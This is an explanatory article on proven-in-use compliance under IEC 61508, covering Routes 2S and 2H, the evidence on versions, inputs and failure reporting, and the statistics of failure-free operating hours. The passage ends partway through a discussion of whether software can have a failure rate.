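# Proven in use under IEC 61508: Route 2S for software and Route 2H for hardware

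## The compliance routes and how to choose between them

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of a plant's or machine's safety that depends on electrical, electronic and programmable equipment working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first issued it as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998). Of its seven parts, the first four are mandatory for anyone who claims compliance and the rest are guidance, as Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety* (2026). The standard normally requires engineers to develop safety equipment by prescribed methods. Under strict conditions, it also accepts equipment as "proven in use" if its documented operating history shows that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough.

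Suppose a factory has run forty general-purpose programmable controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and switch motors, around the clock for twelve years without trouble. The manufacturer did not develop them to IEC 61508. An engineer now wants to use the same model to stop a cutting machine whenever someone opens its guard. Such equipment is common in older plants. According to ProcessOnline's *Legacy systems and today's safety standards*, most programmable systems in use before 1995 lack the certification that later products carry. How much the twelve-year record helps the engineer depends on which of the standard's requirements it is meant to satisfy.

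### What the controller has to achieve

Stopping the blades is a safety function. Every safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on a risk analysis. Each level has a tolerable range for dangerous failures, which are failures that stop the function from working when needed or that create the hazard themselves.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
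|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The low-demand column is for functions needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. Operators open a machine guard several times a shift, so the right-hand column applies here. If the risk analysis asks for SIL 2, the whole function (guard switch, controller and the contactor that cuts the power) may fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours, or about 114 years of running. The scale ends at 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, the lowest figures that anyone may claim for a single system (IEC, 1998).

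Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, such as a relay contact welding shut or a capacitor drying out. Engineers can't predict which unit will fail next, but with enough units they can estimate a failure rate. Systematic failures, which include all software failures, come from faults that people put into the specification, design or manufacture, and they recur whenever the triggering conditions do. For example, a firmware fault might block the stop command when two guards open in the same millisecond. All forty controllers would contain the fault, but twelve years might pass without anything triggering it. An identical backup controller would fail at the same moment as the first.

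Reliability calculations cannot always account for systematic faults, as Lundteigen notes, so the standard grades them separately. Systematic capability, graded from SC 1 to SC 4 to match the SILs, expresses the confidence that the systematic faults of an element (the standard's word for a part of a safety system, such as a sensor, a valve or a piece of software) are under control. The grade holds only for a stated function, and only if the integrator follows the element's safety manual. A good failure rate is therefore not enough for a SIL claim, which must also meet the requirements for architectural constraints and systematic capability that ABB's *SIL Methodology* lists alongside the target failure measure.

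### Two questions, five routes

Since 2010, the standard has offered named routes for two of these three requirements. Routes ending in S deal with systematic faults, and those ending in H deal with hardware architecture.

| Requirement | Route | Basis of the claim | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic capability | 1S | Development that complied with the standard | Hardware and software |
| Systematic capability | 2S | Documented operating history: proven in use | Hardware and software |
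| Systematic capability | 3S | Later assessment of a development that did not comply | Pre-existing software only |
| Hardware architecture | 1H | Safe failure fraction and hardware fault tolerance | Hardware |
| Hardware architecture | 2H | Field reliability data and a minimum of redundancy | Hardware |

Hardware fault tolerance is the number of hardware faults a subsystem can have and still do its job. The safe failure fraction is the share of a device's failures that either put it into a safe state or are detected by its own diagnostics. Under Route 1H, a higher fraction permits a higher SIL for the same redundancy. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, Route 2H drops the fraction requirement if the design has enough redundancy and users' records provide adequate failure rates.

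A programmable controller needs a compliance route for both its software and its hardware. Its firmware needs Route 1S, 2S or 3S. Its circuit boards can also contain design mistakes, and they must follow Route 1S or 2S because Route 3S is for software only. The hardware architecture needs Route 1H or 2H. The engineer must also calculate the effect of random hardware failures and show how the system behaves when it detects a fault. Operating history under the proven-in-use clauses does not exempt the engineer from these last three requirements. IEC explained in 2005, in an answer to a frequently asked question reprinted in Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware...*, that proven in use can replace only the design requirements against systematic failure.

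### Proven in use is Route 2S

Routes 2S and 2H are easy to confuse because both draw on field records, but IEC uses clause 7.4.10 of Part 2 for Route 2S. In IEC's draft of Part 2 (2025), that clause is titled "Requirements for systematic safety integrity of proven in use elements (Route 2s)", while 7.4.4 covers the limits on hardware architecture and 7.4.5 covers the calculation of random failures. IEC's specification on reused software (2016) also places Route 2S in 7.4.10 of the 2010 edition. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, likewise equates proven in use with Route 2S and lists Route 2H separately as a similar concept. Cristal Standards' *How Operational History Can Justify Safety Integrity Level Capability* (2026), an article by a consultant, contradicts the IEC texts by equating proven in use with Route 2H and treating 7.4.10 as a way to justify random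 hardware failure rates.

The consultant's article also says that readers must still show systematic capability by "Route 1S/2S". Route 2S is the proven-in-use route, so this contradicts the article's earlier claim that proven in use cannot provide systematic capability. An engineer who followed the article could collect years of hardware failure rates and still have no case for the firmware. The opposite mistake is at least as bad. A supplier with a sound Route 2S file might assume it also covers redundancy, and use a single controller where the architecture rules require two.

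The confusion is partly understandable, because the first edition of IEC 61508 asked for historical data on both random and systematic failures in a single proven-in-use claim. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, still applies much the same calculation to both kinds of failure together, as Analog Devices points out, whereas IEC 61508 uses it to support systematic integrity.

### Choosing a route for systematic faults

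Before choosing a route, the engineer can reduce the amount of software that needs justifying by separating the safety functions from the rest. If the controller also runs a conveyor and counts packages, all of its software counts as safety software unless the design keeps the functions adequately independent. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), an industry group's guide for assessors, extends that separation to every shared resource, including memory, processor time, and inputs and outputs.

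Route 1S depends on how the developers worked at the time, so nobody can add it afterwards. For a bought-in part, it usually comes as a certificate. The 61508 Association has assessors check that the certified release is the one going into the product, and that the certificate covers the hardware and build tools in use. A certificate may, for instance, leave out the communication software. Where a suitable certified controller is on the market, buying it will often be cheaper than building a case for the old one. People tend to turn to operating history when they lack that option or have already installed the equipment, and The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) warns them that the requirements are "very demanding". The end user keeps overall responsibility, even after handing the assessment to a supplier.

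Route 2S fits a mature product that has changed little and has a large, well-kept field record. It is the natural candidate when the source code is unavailable, but too few operating hours can quickly rule it out. Analog Devices calculates that a high-demand SIL 2 function needs 30 million hours without failure at 95% confidence, and each step up or down the SIL scale changes the figure tenfold. The factory's forty controllers, running for twelve years, have accumulated about 4.2 million hours. By hours alone, that would be enough for SIL 1 but far short of SIL 2. The manufacturer may have sold thousands of the same model and could have enough hours, provided it also tracked versions, units in service and reported faults. For software, IEC's 2016 specification covers proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2.

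Route 3S replaces missing history with work on the software itself. The 61508 Association presents it as the route for software without enough operating hours for Route 2S. The assessor expects, among other things:

- a full specification of what the software must do in its new application, as rigorous as for any other element of the same systematic capability;
- a design specification precise enough to check against those requirements;
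- documented reviews and tests that reach all parts of the code;
- an analysis of credible failure mechanisms, with measures against each;
- proof that functions the new application does not need cannot interfere, whether because someone has removed or disabled them, partitioned them off or tested extensively for interference;
- a plan for use that fixes the configuration, the hardware and software environment and, if necessary, the tools that build the code.

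For the forty controllers, the manufacturer would therefore have to do the work or open its source code and design records to someone who could. Good records from a non-compliant development shorten the job considerably. If the records are gone, the team has to reconstruct specifications for old code, and writing new software under Route 1S may cost less. A clear advantage of Route 3S over operating history is that a reviewer who reads the code can find the two-guards fault before the coincidence happens.

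Expected changes matter as much as past ones when choosing a route. A proven-in-use claim covers only the releases that accumulated the operating hours, and a firmware update introduces code that has none. The 61508 Association describes a way to combine routes over a product's life. An earlier release with a full operating history and a satisfactory defect record becomes the baseline under Route 2S. The supplier then applies Route 3S to the changes between that baseline and the present release, and develops everything afterwards under Route 1S. A manufacturer that plans regular updates will need Route 1S in any case, so it only has to choose a route for its existing software.

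Each route for reused software also requires a safety manual, which sets out the configuration, the outstanding defects, the assumptions behind the claim and the rules the integrator must follow. If the best available claim is still below the function's SIL, the designer has to combine the element with others to reach the required capability.

The choice of hardware route depends on different evidence. Route 1H needs a detailed analysis of how the components fail and which failures the diagnostics detect, which normally only the manufacturer can supply. Route 2H suits an operator with good records of failures and room for redundant equipment. Neither choice determines the other, so a controller may well combine Route 2S for its design faults with Route 1H for its architecture.

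### From the first edition to the third

The first edition contained most of these ideas without the names. Part 2, published in 2000, set out the conditions for proven in use in clauses 7.4.7.6 to 7.4.7.12. The previous conditions of use had to be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close to them. Where they differed, the supplier had to show by analysis and testing that unrevealed systematic faults were still unlikely enough. Assessors had to weigh the evidence against the complexity and novelty of the design and the consequences of a failure. Part 3 had a separate clause, 7.4.2.11, which later became Route 3S. It admitted previously developed software without historical data if analysis and testing supported it. This was a different concept from proven in use, according to the IEC answer that Omron reprints.

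The second edition replaced the first on 30 April 2010. It named the routes, introduced the term systematic capability and added Route 2H. Its cross-reference for Route 2S is awkward because Part 3, on software, refers users to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2, which excludes software from its scope. IEC wrote the 2016 specification to give software its own text.

IEC released a committee draft of the third edition in autumn 2022. Ladkin wrote in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022) that a fair amount in it would make some people "very unhappy". The final ballot closed on 13 November 2026. No notice of publication had appeared by early December, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. The 2010 edition remains current until the third is published.

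The largest change for operating history is in software. The third edition of Part 3 (2026) incorporates the 2016 specification into Clause 7 and adds requirements for SC 3 and SC 4. The third edition of Part 7 (2026) revises the annex on proven in use, with new wording, explanations and examples. A supplier now collecting evidence for reused software in a SIL 3 function should plan for the new Clause 7, because the assessment may well take place after it comes into force.

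## Route 2S for software: documenting past use, changes and failures

A supplier who claims Route 2S for software has to show what the software did, which version did it, on what hardware, and how anyone would have known if it had failed. Clause 7.4.10 of Part 2 (2010) requires the element to have a "clearly restricted and specified functionality" and its new operating conditions to be "sufficiently close to" the old ones (quoted in Ladkin, 2012, *Hot Issues in Software Safety Standardisation*). As in the first edition, the supplier must cover any difference between the old and new conditions by analysis and testing. The failure records must be good enough to support the claim, and all the evidence must concern one specific configuration of the element.

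A temperature transmitter that turns one reading into one output meets the first condition fairly easily, but a general-purpose controller does not, because its users can program it to do almost anything. For the cutting machine, the supplier would have to limit the claim to what the guard function needs, such as reading digital inputs, evaluating simple logic and switching an output.

Clause 7.4.2.12 of Part 3 refers software to a clause that was not written for it, so suppliers have to work out for themselves what "sufficiently close" means for code. A relay's conditions of use are mostly physical, such as temperature and vibration. These affect firmware only indirectly, through the inputs the code receives and their order and timing.

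### A sensor with a good record

By 2013 the German national committee considered the criteria inappropriate. Ladkin took part in the committee's discussions. He wrote to a mailing list of safety engineers that there was a lack of examples showing how a claim could go wrong (*Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, 2013), and he supplied a fictional one in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (2013).

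A respected manufacturer offers a rugged temperature sensor for a SIL 1 function in a new plant. Version 1.4 of its software has run in 100 sensors over the past year, totalling just over half a million hours, with no dangerous failure. That is ample for the upper limit of the SIL 1 band, which is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The only change is that new sensors contain 16-bit peripheral chips, because the chip maker has discontinued the 8-bit model. The chip maker has extensive evidence that the 16-bit successor executes the old instructions identically, and the assessor accepts it.

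The earlier plants normally ran at about 100°C and 95% humidity. When something went wrong, the sensors might face 500°C and caustic substances for some hours, after which the operators shut the plant down and the software restarted. The new plant reaches those extremes for a few hours every day. They are within the sensor's specification, so the assessor judges the use to be sufficiently similar. The sensor then fails as follows:

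1. The new chips are more sensitive to the environment and raise exceptions (error signals to the processor) more often, sometimes four at once.
2. The software logs each exception with its parameters, but the log has room for only two such bursts.
3. The new plant keeps running, so no restart clears the log.
4. The third burst overflows the log's memory and the software stops.

The sensor now fails dangerously about once every two weeks, some 300 times as often as SIL 1 permits.

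Ladkin blames the lax wording. A careful assessor could have objected even under the 2010 text, since the clause calls for analysis and testing of differences, and a test that repeated the extremes without a restart would have exposed the overflow. But the sensor had been exposed to such temperatures before, and its designers had allowed for them. Only the frequency of these extremes had changed, and the word "sufficiently" left the assessor to judge whether that mattered.

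### What the 2016 specification requires

The German committee finished a replacement text on 4 July 2013. According to Ladkin's announcement, *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (2013), it was about three pages long and intended to become an IEC technical specification. IEC published a specification, TS 61508-3-1, in July 2016. IEC uses this format when it cannot get enough support for a full standard or when a subject is still developing, so TS 61508-3-1 has less standing than Part 3. It is much stricter than 7.4.10, as applying its main requirements to the guard controller shows.

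| What the supplier must document | Example for the guard controller |
|---|---|
| The software's function, as fully as for new software, and its previous use | What the firmware does between a guard opening and the stop command; what the forty controllers have been running |
| All combinations of input data in the intended use | Each guard open or closed, the reset button, the controller's own diagnostic messages |
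| All sequences in which the functions will run | Guard opens, blades stop, guard closes, operator resets; guard opens again during the reset |
| Timing within those sequences | Two guards opening in the same millisecond |
| Relative frequency of each combination | Guard openings as a share of everything the controller handles, then and now |
| Identical hardware and demand profile | Same processor, memory, clock and bus behaviour; demands in the same pattern |

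Every combination in the claim must have occurred in the previous use, with the same relative frequency as in the future use. The sensor claim would have failed this requirement because the extremes made up a far larger share of the new plant's operation. It would probably have failed the requirement for identical hardware too. For the guard controller, the supplier would have to find past occasions when two inputs changed in the same millisecond. If there were none, the supplier would at least have to notice the gap, and that combination would fall outside the claim and have to meet a separate clause, 4.8.

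IEC's notes make listing every combination somewhat more manageable. A "function" is defined at the level of the requirements specification, such as stopping the blades, so the supplier need not trace every subroutine. Mathematical partitioning can shorten the list of inputs. If the code treats all temperatures between 20°C and 80°C alike, for instance, one range can represent thousands of values. Most timing relations can be reduced to a shortest and a longest permissible time. IEC acknowledges that the demonstration could still be difficult where the inputs include analogue data or a clock signal.

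Input data include anything the hardware generates internally, such as diagnostics. Engineers can easily miss these inputs because they don't appear on wiring diagrams. The exceptions from the sensor's new chips were inputs of this kind.

Identical inputs do not guarantee identical behaviour either, because software can carry hidden internal states. Clause 4.7 of the specification restricts reuse further for this reason. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give an example from the Linux kernel in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. The kernel leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up so that its random-number generator can use the leftover contents as a seed. Two start-ups can therefore begin from different states. Someone reportedly treated the uncleared memory as a fault and zeroed it, and the generator stopped working effectively.

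As well as documenting past use, the supplier must test the software together with the hardware it will run on. For each property in the description, the test record needs a goal, the details of the test, an estimate of the confidence the test gives, and an argument that this confidence is appropriate. One goal might be that the controller sends the stop command within 20 milliseconds of a guard opening, under full communication load. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, 3,000 successful trials would give 95% confidence that the controller misses this goal less than once in a thousand openings, provided that the trials represent real openings. The supplier can reuse earlier test results, but the tests and analysis have to cover the intended application, including faults, overload and operator error.

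The German committee's own list, which Ladkin presented in 2012, also calls for identical software interfaces, libraries, operating system and compiler. The list records a national committee's observations, and nobody has to comply with it. A supplier would still do well to record those items, since an assessor may well question a difference in any of them. Ladkin called the whole set "a hugely high hurdle" and thought that very few companies, if any, knew their software's past in such detail.

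### Versions and changes

Operating hours count only for the version that accumulated them, because a small edit can introduce a serious fault, even in code that nobody touched. Suppose the manufacturer corrects a display message in the controller's firmware. The guard routine is unchanged, but it may now sit at a different memory address or wait slightly longer for the processor. A new compiler can alter the machine code of every routine even if the source is unchanged. Compilers can introduce quirks that the source code does not contain, as Ladkin points out, and the linker that assembles the final program may add more. On a strict reading, the count of operating hours therefore restarts at zero whenever the program is recompiled.

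The supplier therefore needs to know which program ran where. In The 61508 Association's software assessment template (2016), configuration management covers the compilers and other development tools as well as the code. The supplier must be able to rebuild earlier versions, justify every modification with an impact analysis, and keep master copies for as long as the software is in service. An old product with a good reputation may fail these requirements, because if nobody knows whether the units in the field run release 3.1 or 3.4, their operating hours cannot count for either.

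An impact analysis traces what a change can affect, but it may not be enough to preserve a proven-in-use claim. In the rest of Ladkin's story, the manufacturer enlarges the log, checks that the correction introduces no new fault, and replaces version 1.4, which Ladkin calls "disproven in use", with version 1.5. The manufacturer still cannot call the sensor proven in use, because the software is new, the environment differs from the recorded one, and there may be other faults that the old records don't show.

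Good modular design helps the manufacturer here, because the code that processes temperatures is separate from the code that writes the log. The manufacturer has also kept its specifications and formal verification (mathematical proof that code meets its specification). It rewrites the logging code and persuades assessors about the design with an impact analysis, which is the kind of evidence Route 3S requires. The earlier operating history does not count towards version 1.5, so its hours start from zero and reach half a million only after another 100 sensors have run for up to a year.

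A customer then wants to use the sensor in a SIL 2 function, for which half a million operating hours are too few. The manufacturer asks for two or three more years, and the customer buys from a competitor that keeps poorer records but followed the prescribed development methods. IEC 61508 permits this because compliant development requires no operating hours. Ladkin leaves open whether the manufacturer did anything wrong.

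The 61508 Association is less strict about versions. Its guide lets a supplier treat an unbroken series of releases as one effective release, given a quantitative justification. A convincing justification might show that the compiled guard routine is byte-for-byte identical in every release and that its measured timing has not changed. Releases that only add display languages could pass this test, but a change of compiler would probably fail it. The problem is harder for a controller on a plant network, which may need security patches so often that no release stays in service long enough to build up a record.

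### Who would have noticed a failure?

A record without failures is evidence only if any failures would have been recorded. For example, one of the forty controllers might miss a stop command on a packaging line, causing two boxes to collide. The operator might then hit the emergency stop and switch the controller off and on again, which wipes its memory. If the line then runs and the incident is logged as "jam cleared", the manufacturer may never hear of the failure. In Ladkin's experience of such records, "only those failures were noted which happened to result in something noteworthy".

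Some failures have no visible effect. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a chemical reactor whose sensor reports a brief, false temperature spike. The safety function should open a relief valve. If it doesn't, nothing happens, because the reactor was never hot. The function has still failed, and it might fail again in a real emergency.

A record with no failures is much weaker evidence when operators under-report. If they report one failure in five, there is about an even chance (0.8³, or 51%) that three failures will all go unreported. A supplier relying on the database could then honestly write "no failures" even though the software had failed three times.

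Ladkin and Littlewood accept only perfect detection, meaning that the records contain every failure, including those that other failures mask, and no false alarms. The 61508 Association's guide sets a more attainable standard: a database of faults found by the supplier and by users, and an estimate of the true fault rate that allows for under-reporting. The supplier needs evidence for that estimate and could, for example, fit automatic recorders at a few sites for six months and count how many of the recorded faults reached the service desk. The recorder should be independent of the software under study, because a program that has stopped can't log its own failure and because the logging code itself can fail, as it did in Ladkin's example.

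The computer scientist Martyn Thomas, replying to Ladkin in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013), proposed that independent auditors certify how a company records failures and changes, and repeat the audit every year. The company would report every failure, software change or unforeseen change in the operating environment to an independent assessor, who would decide whether the safety case still held. If it did not, the owner would have to make the system safe by other means or take it out of service. Under this scheme, the owner would bear the risk of a false claim. Route 2S would also become a continuing duty, which is appropriate because a later failure can invalidate the evidence.

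### What an assessor asks for

Assessors who use The 61508 Association's guide begin with the scope of the element and its release history, then check that configuration management covered every part of it throughout the period of the claim. Next, they ask how many copies were running. Auditable records of individual licence sales or downloads can count as evidence, but blocks of untraceable licences do not, because nobody can show they were used. The supplier must also justify its assumption about how much of the time each copy runs.

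These two checks can reduce the claimed operating hours considerably. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 licences and multiplies that number by the 8,760 hours in a year to get 87.6 million hours. If it can trace only 6,000 licences, to factories that run two eight-hour shifts five days a week, the figure falls to about 25 million.

The assessor then compares the operational profiles, examines the fault history and checks the final calculation against the SIL target, together with a confidence estimate. According to the guide, fault density should also be falling overall. A falling count is reassuring about the supplier's maintenance, but it usually means the supplier has been correcting faults, and each correction creates a new version. A supplier who cites the improvement therefore cannot treat all the releases as the same software without the justification for merging them.

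The guide is weaker than IEC's specification in that it requires the old and new operational profiles to be "similar", which is close to the wording that allowed Ladkin's sensor to qualify. It also applies to all SILs, whereas the specification goes only up to SIL 2. A supplier who wants a second assessor to accept the claim should follow the specification.

Even a very long record without failures can be insufficient. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a common request from clients who want to use a real-time operating system (one that guarantees response times) in a SIL 3 function. The client has detailed logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function, several times the number required. But the past use is hard to describe, because an operating system retains information from startup to shutdown, so everything it receives in between counts as a single input. Each such sequence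 has probably occurred only once. The client would have to show that the same sequences will occur in the new application, and Ladkin and Littlewood see no practical way to do that.

Loebl (2013), replying to Ladkin's announcement of the German proposal, described a claim of this kind in the nuclear industry. An American company and its partner wanted to use their software in new power reactors on the grounds that it had run for four or five decades without failure. Loebl worked on proven in use for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission from 2008 to 2010, and his job was to find grounds for accepting or rejecting the argument. He did not report the outcome, but the length of the record is a reason for doubt. Over such a period the owners had very probably replaced the computers and revised the code, so the assessor would need to know how many of those years belonged to the version on offer.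 The assessor would also need to know who had been looking for failures.

### The third edition

The third edition incorporates the 2016 requirements into Part 3 and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4, so Route 2S no longer goes through Part 2. According to IEC (2026), the new Part 3 also adds requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change), which directly affect any attempt to carry a claim across versions. A new annex covers development tools. In IEC's 2025 draft, it included a section on gaining confidence in a tool from its history of use, so a supplier may need usage records for the compiler as well as for the product.

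On artificial intelligence, IEC's summary of the new Part 1 (2026) lists only a clarified scope and references to external guidance. The 2025 drafts divided software into three technology classes by how far existing safety standards can deal with it. The draft of Part 1 applied to class I, and to class II in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on AI in safety functions. The draft of Part 3, however, included all three classes in its scope and referred to the same specification for details.

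## How many failure-free hours a software claim needs

Annex D of Part 7 lists how much failure-free history a supplier needs for each SIL. The annex is guidance, and its main table comes from one short formula.

Software can have a failure rate even though all its failures are systematic, because the events that trigger them can occur at random. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) point out in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* that deterministic behaviour can still be unpredictable. For example, software may fail when two guards open in the same millisecond. Nobody knows when that will next happen, but if it happens at random about once in ten million hours, so does the failure.

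### The rule for a clean record

Suppose the software fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). For a rate of one in a million and a record of 3 million hours, that is e^(−3), or about 5%. In other words, software that bad would have failed at least once in 19 such records out of 20. A supplier with 3 million clean hours can therefore claim a rate below one in a million at 95% confidence. For any confidence level C, the rule is:

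T ≥ −ln(1 − C) / λ

This works out at about 3/λ for 95% confidence and 4.6/λ for 99%.

For a function that acts on demand, let p be the probability of failure on each demand. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, so to claim with confidence C that the failure probability is no higher than p, the supplier needs n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) demands without a failure. For small p this is almost exactly −ln(1 − C) / p. With p at one in a hundred and 95% confidence, the exact answer is 299 demands and the approximation gives 300. Hours spent waiting do not count, so ten years in which nobody triggers an emergency shutdown provide no evidence that it works.

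Annex D's figures follow from these two rules:

| SIL | Demands without failure, 95% | Demands without failure, 99% | Hours without failure, 95% | Hours without failure, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million |
| 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

At 99% confidence, the forty controllers no longer have enough hours even for SIL 1. The annex does not specify which confidence level to use, so the supplier should agree on one with the assessor before counting the hours.

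Two details of the published table can mislead. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reprint the 2010 version with 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99%, which must be a misprint because it is less than the 3 million hours for 95%. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, object that the table presents two-sided confidence intervals, although users only care whether the failure probability is low enough. The numbers of hours and demands are already one-sided, though the SIL bands have two ends. A two-sided 95% interval would need about 3.7/λ.

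### Which end of the band?

IEC calculated the table from the stricter end of each SIL band. SIL 2 allows up to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, but the table's 30 million hours are based on 10⁻⁷. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, uses the upper limit, so he needs only a tenth as many hours, or 3 million for SIL 2. This is why half a million hours were enough for his fictional temperature sensor at SIL 1, where Annex D would require 3 million.

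Analog Devices mentions one argument for the stricter figure, which is that an element is only part of a safety function and should account for perhaps a tenth of the permitted failure rate. Another option is to use the function's actual target. If the risk analysis allows 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, 5.7 million failure-free hours would support that rate at 95% confidence.

Ladkin notes that IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for safety functions but not for software. But a guard function that depends on its firmware cannot be more reliable than the firmware, so Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the software inherits a target. A supplier who works from the upper limit gives the firmware the function's whole failure allowance and leaves nothing for the guard switch and the contactor. Annex D's figures are safer to use unless the system designer has given the software a definite share of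 that allowance.

### After a failure

The annex's formula requires a record without failures. If there have been f dangerous failures, reliability engineers use the chi-square distribution, which any spreadsheet can calculate:

T ≥ χ²(C; 2f + 2) / 2λ

Here χ²(C; k) is the value that a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom stays below with probability C. With no failures, the formula reduces to the earlier rule. The table gives the number by which to multiply 1/λ:

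| Dangerous failures | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 10.0 |

The car industry's ISO 26262 uses the same formula at 70% confidence, according to Analog Devices. At that level, it takes 12 million failure-free hours to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, compared with 30 million at 95%.

The formula has limited use for software. If the supplier corrects the fault behind a failure, the new version starts with no hours, and if not, the product has a known dangerous fault. IEC's criteria for trusted software modules, in section C.2.10 of Part 7, allow no safety-related failures. Analog Devices reports that some engineers restart the count after any systematic failure, but adds that it can be hard to tell from field data whether a failure was systematic.

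### A fleet of 2,000 controllers

Suppose a manufacturer has 2,000 controllers in the field, and all have run around the clock for three years without a dangerous failure, for a total of 52.6 million hours. But the manufacturer changed the firmware 14 months ago, so only the hours since then were logged on the version it now offers. Only 40% of those hours come from machines whose duty is comparable with the new application.

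| Hours counted | Total | SIL by Annex D's table, 99% | SIL by the upper band limit, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units, three years | 52.6 million | 2 | 3 |
| Since the firmware change | 20.4 million | 1 | 2 |
| Comparable duty only | 8.2 million | 1 | 2 |
| Comparable duty, with two dangerous failures | 8.2 million | None | 1 |

The last row fails narrowly. With two failures, a claim at 99% confidence needs 8.4 million hours to support a rate of 10⁻⁶, which is the strict limit for SIL 1 and the upper limit for SIL 2. At 95%, it needs only 6.3 million hours, so the same record would pass. A supplier who chooses the confidence level after seeing the result can therefore turn a failed claim into a successful one.

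Even the full 52.6 million hours would not be enough for a Route 2S claim. The supplier would still need the evidence on past inputs, versions and failure reporting, and the 2016 specification only covers claims up to SIL 2, whatever the total. According to IEC, a record of past use will rarely be enough on its own to show the necessary safety integrity.

### Ten systems, 100,000 hours, one year

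Some engineers know a much lower figure, 100,000 operating hours, from the "field experience" technique in section B.5.4 of Part 7 (2000). The technique also requires an unchanged specification, ten systems in different applications and at least one year of service. It is meant to help engineers avoid faults while they integrate and validate a system, alongside other measures.

The rule does not support a SIL claim, because 100,000 failure-free hours show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, three times the upper limit for SIL 1. The forty controllers would accumulate those hours in 15 weeks. The variety of applications may matter more than the hours, because ten customers are likely to use more of a product's functions than one. IEC also warns that a period of operation does not show that a self-test can detect hardware faults if no hardware failed during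 that period.

### What the formula assumes

Under Annex D, the formula is valid only if demands are independent with respect to the cause of failure, past inputs are distributed like future ones, and there is an adequate way of detecting failures. If the supplier pools hours from several sites, those sites must also run the identical software version and have a "similar" operational profile.

Statisticians call a series of independent demands with a constant chance of failure a Bernoulli process. The equivalent in continuous time is a Poisson process. In both, the chance of a failure in the next demand or hour is the same however long the software has run. Many programs don't behave like this. A program that leaks a little memory every hour, for example, is much more likely to fail after running for a year than just after a restart.

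Ladkin and Littlewood began work on the annex after an engineer, Rolf Spiker, passed on a client's question in 2010. They found the text sparse and sometimes misleading, with less information than a basic statistics course. Assessors had told Ladkin of many developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" and read off a SIL. When he presented the work in 2016, Ladkin added that the annex mixed up the Bernoulli and Poisson models and had not changed since 1997. He especially criticized its advice that the method suits operating systems.

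According to a post in the mailing-list thread *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, the paper aims to clean up the annex. It keeps the mathematics but makes the conditions stricter. It requires perfect failure detection and an identical distribution of past and future inputs, where the annex accepts a similar one. The supplier must also show that no unnoticed influence has affected the record.

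Two examples explain the strictness. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, triggered by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops performing its normal function. The operating records will usually contain no such episodes. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail, even if every other input matches the record. In the other example, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working.

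The calculation can still apply to software that stores earlier inputs. A function that detects a rapid rise in temperature must store past readings, but the engineer can treat the whole sequence of readings as one input to the part that determines whether to act. Software that returns to a known starting state after each demand also qualifies if the supplier proves that it always does so or excludes the exceptions. The guard controller would be a fairly good candidate if its guard routine kept nothing from one opening to the next.

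Annex D also includes a less familiar way to calculate the chance that past use has covered everything a program can do. IEC's example is a program with 4,000 properties to test and 7.5 million past runs. IEC counts only one run in a hundred as meeting the conditions, which leaves 75,000. The chance that at least one property remains untested is then about 3 in 100,000. But this assumes that every property is equally likely to come up. If a property occurs only once in 100,000 runs, there is a 47% chance that the 75,000 runs missed it.

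### Can software have a failure rate?

Daniels and Tudor reject most of this approach. They argue that software, unlike hardware, does not corrode or wear out, and that its chance of success is not the same each time it runs. In one of their examples, a program counts its runs in a 16-bit counter, succeeds 65,535 times, and fails on the next run when the counter overflows. By Annex D's table, those 65,535 successful runs would have been enough for SIL 3 at 99% confidence. In another example, a program that cannot handle 29 February starts on 1 March 2016 and runs correctly for almost four years before it fails.

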